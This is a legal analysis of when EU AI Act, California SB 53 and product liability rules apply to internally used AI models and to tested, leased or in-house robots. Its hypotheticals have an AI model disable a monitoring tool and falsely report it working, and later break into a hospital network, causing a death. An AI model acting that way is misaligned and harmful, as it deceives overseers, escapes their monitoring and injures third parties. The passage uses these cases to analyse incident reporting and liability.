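In February 2027, a San Francisco company with annual revenue of $2 billion finishes a general-purpose model that it trained from scratch with 3 × 10^26 operations. From 1 March, its engineers use the model to write code for invoicing software that the company sells to businesses in the EU. These customers use the software but never interact with the model.

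Under the Commission's approach, the model would already be on the EU market if the company had built it from the same training run as something it already sold there. But this is a new model from a new training run, and the company has not supplied it to anyone.

A developer might use its own model internally to suggest code, most of which its engineers rewrite. The company could switch the model off without customers noticing. The exception for non-essential internal processes in Recital 97 of the EU AI Act then seems to apply, unless models with systemic risk fall outside it, as the recital's next sentence suggests. If the company later gives up its night shift because the model now repairs faults by itself, it is difficult to deny that from then on the model is essential for providing the service.

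The Commission could therefore argue that the company placed the model on the EU market by 14 June at the latest. The company could reasonably reply that it never supplied the model to anyone, and that the Commission states in its own guidelines that their examples should follow the Blue Guide, which requires a supply between two parties. It could also reply that it has put no system into service in the EU, because its engineers are all in California. A court could accept either the company's argument, which is closer to the Act's definitions, or the Commission's, which is closer to the purpose of the rules.

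The output route does not resolve the dispute. Code is an output of the coding system, so the system comes under the Act if people in the EU use the code. But the system is not high-risk, and the Act imposes few obligations on its provider.

The company's position becomes much weaker on 1 September, when it gives 12 engineers in Dublin access. It is now making a system that contains its own model available for its own use in the EU. Under recital 97 the model should count as placed on the market, and the company can no longer rely on the exception for inessential processes.

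| Situation | Duties for the model under the AI Act | Internal-use duties in California |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in San Francisco try out code suggestions | Probably none, but disputed for a model with systemic risk | Yes, with a review if the use is extensive |
| The service depends on the model | Yes on the Commission's reading, disputed | Yes |
| Engineers in Dublin use it too | Probably yes | Yes |
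| Customers in the EU can use it | Yes | Yes, and a public report before release |

If the duties apply, the company needs a representative in the EU, technical documentation and a copyright policy. It must assess the model's systemic risks and protect the model against theft. It must also publish a summary of the training content, which would reveal that the model exists. A company that wants to keep the model secret therefore has a strong reason not to use it in the EU.

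On the Commission's approach, a company that plans to use a model in an essential process for European customers is planning to place it on the market, so it should notify the Commission around the start of the training run. A company that did not do so may already be late. A cautious company would write to the AI Office around the start of training, explain the intended use and state that it does not accept that the Act applies.

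The company's duties in California do not depend on what happens in Dublin. It has to manage the risks of internal use from the start, and it should complete its review before the engineers begin using the model extensively. 1 March is a safer deadline for the review than 14 June. The company's quarterly summaries should also cover the model.

In July the model switches off a monitoring tool that was slowing its repairs and reports that the tool is working. This could be a critical safety incident under SB 53 if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company would then have 15 days to report it and would have to say that it involved internal use. Whether the company must also report it under the AI Act depends on whether the model was on the market in July, which is unresolved.

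If the company starts selling the model in the EU in November, that question matters much less. A company that has signed the code must then describe its internal use since March in its report on the model. If the company instead retires the model without selling it, and never made it available in Dublin, the AI Office may never learn that it existed. California will have received the confidential summaries, but SB 53 does not require the company to include the evaluation data behind them.

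## Liability when a tested, leased or in-house product causes harm

Companies owe most of the duties described so far to regulators. The law on compensating people injured by a robot or an AI system has its own rules for when it applies.

A person injured by a prototype in a laboratory or a robot in a shop can sue for negligence, but must prove that the company was careless. Under *strict liability*, or liability without proof of fault, the person only has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Strict liability usually applies only to products that the maker has released in some way, and liability law defines release differently than regulators do.

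A company can comply with every testing rule and still be strictly liable for harm caused by a trial. For example, the AI Act's protection for supervised tests does not affect compensation claims.

### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the product liability directive of 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, so some summaries, including the European Parliament's, do too. The old directive covers products supplied before 9 December, so under the original text neither law would have covered a product first supplied on that day. A correction published in May 2026 closed the gap.

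A robot that a customer first rented in November 2026 stays under the old law even if it injures someone in 2030.

The new directive expressly counts software as a product. The old one did not mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered a program that customers download. DataGuidance notes that recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is excluded if its developers work outside any commercial activity.

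An injured person sues under national law, which member states must bring into line with the directive by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, the claimant normally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but an old statute that clearly excludes software may leave them little room. After an injury in early 2027, a lawyer should first check whether the country's new law is in force.

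Once in force, the national laws should be nearly identical, because states may not give more or less protection than the directive allows. The main exception concerns defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. Makers normally have a defence in such cases, but a state can keep an existing rule that removes it, or remove it for certain kinds of product. This matters for trials of new technology. A maker's own ignorance is not enough for the defence, which depends on what science could have revealed.

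### The maker's defence that it never released the product

Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Doubt about whether a pilot counts as either step therefore favours the injured person.

The directive defines placing on the market almost exactly as the AI Act does. It defines putting into service as the first use of a product in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free, if nobody has placed it on the market before. Unlike the AI Act and machinery law, it does not require use for the *intended purpose*. Read literally, the definition could cover a robot moving dummy crates in a customer's warehouse, a use that machinery law would probably treat as a test.

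A fully literal reading would go too far, because every prototype would enter service when an engineer at a commercial company first switched it on. Courts will probably look for a limit, and two judgments under the 1985 directive suggest what it might be. They offer only indirect guidance on the new wording, because the 1985 directive used a different phrase, "put into circulation", and did not define it.

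In *Veedfald* (2001), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Communities, a Danish patient was due to receive his brother's kidney in November 1990. Staff flushed the kidney with a fluid made by another hospital's dispensary. The fluid was defective, an artery became blocked, and the surgeons could not use the kidney. The county that owned both hospitals argued that it was not liable because the fluid had never left its control, the patient had not meant to buy it, and public money paid for everything.

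The court rejected all of these arguments. It interpreted the exemptions strictly and found that the maker's continuing control could not be decisive when the patient had to place himself under that control to be treated. It did not matter whether the hospital had made the fluid or bought it. Public funding did not make the work charitable, and the county admitted that a private hospital would have been liable. The court also rejected the objection that the hospital was providing a service, because the claim concerned a defective product used in the service, not a defect in the service itself.

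The judgment left a limited exemption, mainly for cases in which someone other than the producer, such as a thief, took the product out of the manufacturing process. It also covers uses contrary to the producer's intention, for example before manufacture is complete. A company that deliberately sends an unfinished robot to a customer is unlikely to qualify, because it intended the use.

The other case, O'Byrne, concerned a child who suffered severe injury after a vaccination in 1992. The law extinguishes claims ten years after a product enters circulation, so the French manufacturer wanted the period to start as early as possible. According to the UK Supreme Court's *OB v Aventis Pasteur SA* (2010), the manufacturer had sent the dose to its wholly owned British subsidiary on 18 September 1992, and the claimant sued the manufacturer on 16 October 2002.

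The Court of Justice of the European Communities explains in its *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-127/04* (2006) that a product enters circulation when it leaves the maker's production process and enters a marketing process in the form offered to the public. Sending it to a subsidiary may not be enough, even if the subsidiary pays an invoice. National courts must decide whether the two companies are so closely linked that the subsidiary is in reality part of the producer.

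Veedfald is a better guide than O'Byrne to whether a maker can avoid liability altogether. The court set the O'Byrne test for a time limit, where it wanted a neutral and predictable date, whereas in Veedfald it read the exemption from liability strictly to protect injured people. A company that tests prototypes could argue that they have not entered a "marketing process", as the O'Byrne test requires, but neither had the fluid in Veedfald. The new directive also expressly includes companies that make products for their own use, which strengthens the case for following Veedfald.

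O'Byrne also shows that regulators and courts may use different dates for the same product. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a parent that passes a finished system to a subsidiary may already have supplied it. A court deciding on compensation can instead treat the two companies as one producer and use the date when the system first reaches an outside customer or is first used.

### What the injured person must still show

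Under the directive, only people can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used professionally, or the defective product itself. If a robot drops a crate on a worker's foot, the worker can claim for the injury and a broken personal phone, but the warehouse cannot claim for the crate. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant has normally suffered none of these kinds of damage and has to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

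A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the effect of any ability to keep learning after release and how the maker presented the product. A clear warning that a feature is unfinished may lower the safety that users are entitled to expect from it. But Article 15 does not let a contract exclude or limit liability to the injured person, so a consent form cannot waive that liability.

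The court must presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a company skips such requirements because it wrongly classified a pilot as a test, this presumption may help the claimant. Once a claim is plausible, the court can also order the company to disclose evidence, such as the detailed logs that testing companies tend to keep. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.

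### Release in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Many states started from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by legal scholars. The section applies to a person who "sells" a defective product and is in the business of selling such products (text reproduced in Siggins, 1986, *Drug Manufacturers' Liability*). A free loan is not a sale, so courts had to decide whether to read "sells" literally.

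In *Delaney v. Towmotor Corporation* (1964), the Second Circuit upheld a verdict against a manufacturer that had lent a new model of forklift to a New York dock company to try out. Seven weeks later, the overhead guard collapsed on William Delaney, a dock worker. The jury found Towmotor strictly liable, though not negligent in its design. Judge Henry Friendly saw no sensible reason to give Delaney fewer rights than if his employer had made a nominal down payment on a machine it could return. The court thought the Restatement mentioned sales because they were the most common case. It left open whether a *dealer* that lent a machine for free would also be strictly liable.

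In *Armstrong Rubber Co. v. Urquidez* (1978), the Supreme Court of Texas reached the opposite result. Clemente Urquidez drove trucks for a company that ran a tyre-testing track, where Armstrong supplied the trucks and the tyres. A front tyre blew out at 60 miles an hour, the truck overturned in soft sand, and he died. The tyre that failed was an ordinary spare, not the one under test, and was of the same quality as tyres that Armstrong sold across the country.

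The jury found the tyre defective, and the lower courts awarded his widow $75,000 and his son $12,000. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed. It agreed that strict liability does not require a sale, but held that a maker must release the product "in some manner to the consuming public". Selling identical tyres did not meet this requirement, because this tyre had stayed within an industrial testing process.

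Neither employer had bought the product, and both men were at work, so the outcomes are hard to reconcile from the injured person's point of view. The difference is that the dock company was using the forklift for its own work while it decided whether to buy, whereas the track company was carrying out Armstrong's tests under contract. The Texas court distinguished earlier cases in which a supplier had lent equipment in connection with a sale or repair, because in those cases the customer had received the product. A demonstration model lent in the hope of a sale is closer to those cases than to the track company's tests.

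Later law has mostly followed Delaney. The Restatement (Third) of Torts (1998) covers those who sell "or otherwise distribute" products, including lessors and companies that provide a product as a step towards a sale. Some state statutes are narrower. Georgia's refers to property "sold as new property", so a company that only lends robots there can argue that the statute does not cover it, an argument Towmotor did not have in New York.

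### Companies that rent out products

Rental businesses are strictly liable in many states even if they did not make the product. In *Cintrone v. Hertz Truck Leasing* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 1965), Cintrone was riding in a truck his employer had leased from Hertz when the brakes failed and the truck hit a low bridge. The jury cleared Hertz of negligence, but the court ordered a new trial on strict liability, reasoning that customers rely on a rental company's expertise and the company can spread the cost of accidents.

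The court held that the truck had to remain fit for the whole rental period, so Hertz bore the risk of parts wearing out as well as of faults present at the start. In a concurring opinion, Justice Proctor would have limited liability to defects that existed at handover when a lease ran for a year or more and the customer did the maintenance. That distinction would suit robot leases well, since their maintenance terms vary so much.

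In *Price v. Shell Oil Co* (1970), the Supreme Court of California held Shell strictly liable after a ladder on a fuel truck it had leased out broke under an aircraft mechanic. The rule applied even though Shell still owned the truck, but it covers only lessors in the business of leasing, not isolated rentals. Shell sought to recover its loss from its customer under a clause indemnifying it against "any and all claims". The court refused because the clause did not expressly cover strict liability. A robot company with a similar standard clause may also be unable to recover such losses from its customer.

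Strict liability can cover injuries to people other than the customer's staff. A 1976 Delaware ruling, excerpted on Leagle, made a truck rental company strictly liable to an injured bystander.

### Is AI software a product in American law?

A robot is clearly a product, and a fault in its control program makes the whole machine defective. American courts have not settled whether standalone software is also a product.

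The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible property, but also counts other items if their distribution and use are similar enough. In Rodgers v. Christie (2020), a murder victim's mother sued over the earlier release of the man accused of the murder. New Jersey judges used a risk score when deciding whom to release before trial. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product, because it was not commercially distributed and consisted of information and guidance.

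A Florida federal court was more receptive in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a chatbot and the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. In May 2025 it allowed the product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas and expressions in the conversations. This was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, and the parties later settled.

That distinction is hard to apply to generative AI, whose harmful output is both an expression and a result of the design. After Rodgers, claims about internal tools may also be difficult, since lack of commercial distribution was one of the court's two reasons. EU law expressly covers software, so claimants there avoid a long preliminary argument about whether it is a product.

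### An injury in an official field test

In an earlier example, a company lent 50 families a talking toy as a real-world test under Article 60 of the AI Act. Suppose the battery overheats and burns a child. The loan is a supply, and the liability directive has no exception for tests, so the company is very probably strictly liable. The parents' signed agreement to test unfinished speech software does not change this, because nobody would expect such a test to involve burns.

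Harm caused by the feature under test is a harder case. If the toy's advice causes a child a medically recognised psychological injury, the company can argue that the family knew the software was experimental. A court would probably give this argument some weight, but less than if the injured person were an adult volunteer.

Medical studies raise similar questions in the United States. In *Gaston v. Hunter* (1978), a woman suffered lasting injuries after an injection of an investigational drug for back pain. The Arizona Court of Appeals held that the drug's makers were not outside section 402A merely because they had not charged for it, but let the verdicts in their favour stand.

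In *Spedale v. Constellation Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2019), a cancer patient developed mania 19 days after starting a drug in a trial. The FDA had allowed the trial to proceed, an ethics board had reviewed it, and she had signed a consent form. The US District Court for the District of Arizona rejected her manufacturing and design claims for lack of evidence but let her claim about inadequate warnings continue. Alexander, a lawyer who represents drug and device companies, criticised the court for not first asking whether Arizona allows trial participants to sue the sponsor in this way, or whether federal approval of the consent documents blocked the claim. Both questions would also arise in a study of diagnostic software, as would the question of whether the software is a product.

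### An injury during a free robot pilot

The clearest case is the humanoid robot that an Ohio company lent to a Georgia warehouse for ten weeks, and that broke a worker's fingers. The facts closely match Delaney, where a product was also lent free to a prospective customer and an employee was injured weeks later. Most states would probably hold the maker strictly liable if the hand was defective, but the wording of Georgia's statute makes the answer there less certain. The worker normally cannot also sue the warehouse, because workers' compensation replaces claims against one's own employer.

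In the EU, such a loan places the robot on the market, and the maker has no defence based on release.

The three humanoids in the European warehouse were different because the maker kept possession and its engineers ran them in a closed aisle with dummy goods. If a robot left the aisle and knocked over a warehouse worker, the maker would have to prove under the liability directive that running the robots at a customer's site was not a first use in the course of a commercial activity. The directive's wording and the strict approach in Veedfald are both against the maker. Its best argument is that a test comes before the end of manufacture, but a court could easily decide that manufacture ends when a company exposes other people's staff to its machines. In Texas, the maker would have the better case, since the robots never left its testing process.

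If the strict liability claim fails, the worker can still sue for negligence. Letting a test robot escape from a closed aisle would be good evidence of negligence.

### An injury from a leased robot

The Danish maker that rented 20 robots to a retailer placed them on the market on 8 February 2027. It is strictly liable for injuries caused by defects in them, normally for ten years from that date, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the period, but renting a robot out again does not. A customer that makes such a modification without the maker's consent and puts the robot back into use becomes liable as a manufacturer.

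If a gripper wears out in the tenth month and drops a box on someone, the maker can avoid liability under the EU directive by proving that the defect probably arose after it supplied the robot. A rental company in New Jersey could not use that argument under Cintrone. The EU defence fails if the defect comes from software, or the lack of a necessary safety update, that is still within the maker's control. The directive treats the mere ability to supply updates as control, so a maker that updates its robots remotely is responsible for their software long after handover.

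In the EU, a leasing company that only buys robots and rents them out is liable as a distributor only if the injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the leasing company fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. If it brought the robots in from outside the EU itself, it is liable as the importer, alongside the maker. In the United States, it would usually be strictly liable unless it only financed the lease.

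### An injury from internal use

Companies that build products for their own use are manufacturers under Article 4(10)(c). A visitor injured by the Spanish factory's home-made robot cell could claim against the factory without proving fault. The hospital that writes its own tumour-detection software is in the same position as the hospitals in Veedfald, even though medical device law exempts the software from CE marking. American courts mostly treat hospitals as service providers, so a patient in the US would usually need to prove negligence.

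An AI developer's liability depends largely on how the harm reaches the victim. The San Francisco company in the previous section used an unreleased model to write invoicing software. Suppose it also used the model to write a heating controller for homes in the EU, and a coding error causes carbon monoxide poisoning. The controller is a product on the market, so the company is liable as its manufacturer, whether or not the model itself was ever on the market.

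The gap appears when the model itself does the damage. Suppose that while repairing the company's servers, it breaks into a hospital's network and disables it, and a patient in Lyon dies. If only staff in California use the model, the company can argue that there was no first use in the EU, and the wording probably supports that. The argument is weaker if engineers in Dublin also have access, although the company could still reply that the copy that did the damage was running in California.

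In Veedfald, the patient had entered the hospital's care, whereas the patient in Lyon has no connection with the developer. Under the new directive, anyone injured by a defective product can claim, even without such a connection. The family would struggle to prove the defect, but a court must presume it if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

In the United States, the family would face the objections that the developer never released the model and that the model may not be a product. Negligence would be the more realistic claim and would depend on what the company knew about the model's behaviour.

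The table covers strict liability only. It assumes that a defect caused the injury, that the product falls under the new EU directive, and that the country concerned has implemented the directive.

| Activity | Is the maker strictly liable in the EU? | Certainty | Is the maker strictly liable in the US? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy lent to families in an official test | Yes | High, lower for the feature under test | Probably | Medium |
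| Approved study of diagnostic software | Probably | Medium | Possibly, depending on the state | Low |
| Free pilot run by the customer's staff | Yes | High | Probably | Medium, lower where a statute requires a sale |
| Closed test run by the maker at a customer's site | Probably | Low | Probably not | Medium |
| Leased robot | Yes | High | Yes | High |
| Hospital's own diagnostic software | Yes | High | Probably not | Medium |
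| Developer's model, used only by staff in the US | Probably not | Medium | Probably not | Medium |
| Developer's model, also used by staff in the EU | Possibly | Low | Probably not | Medium |
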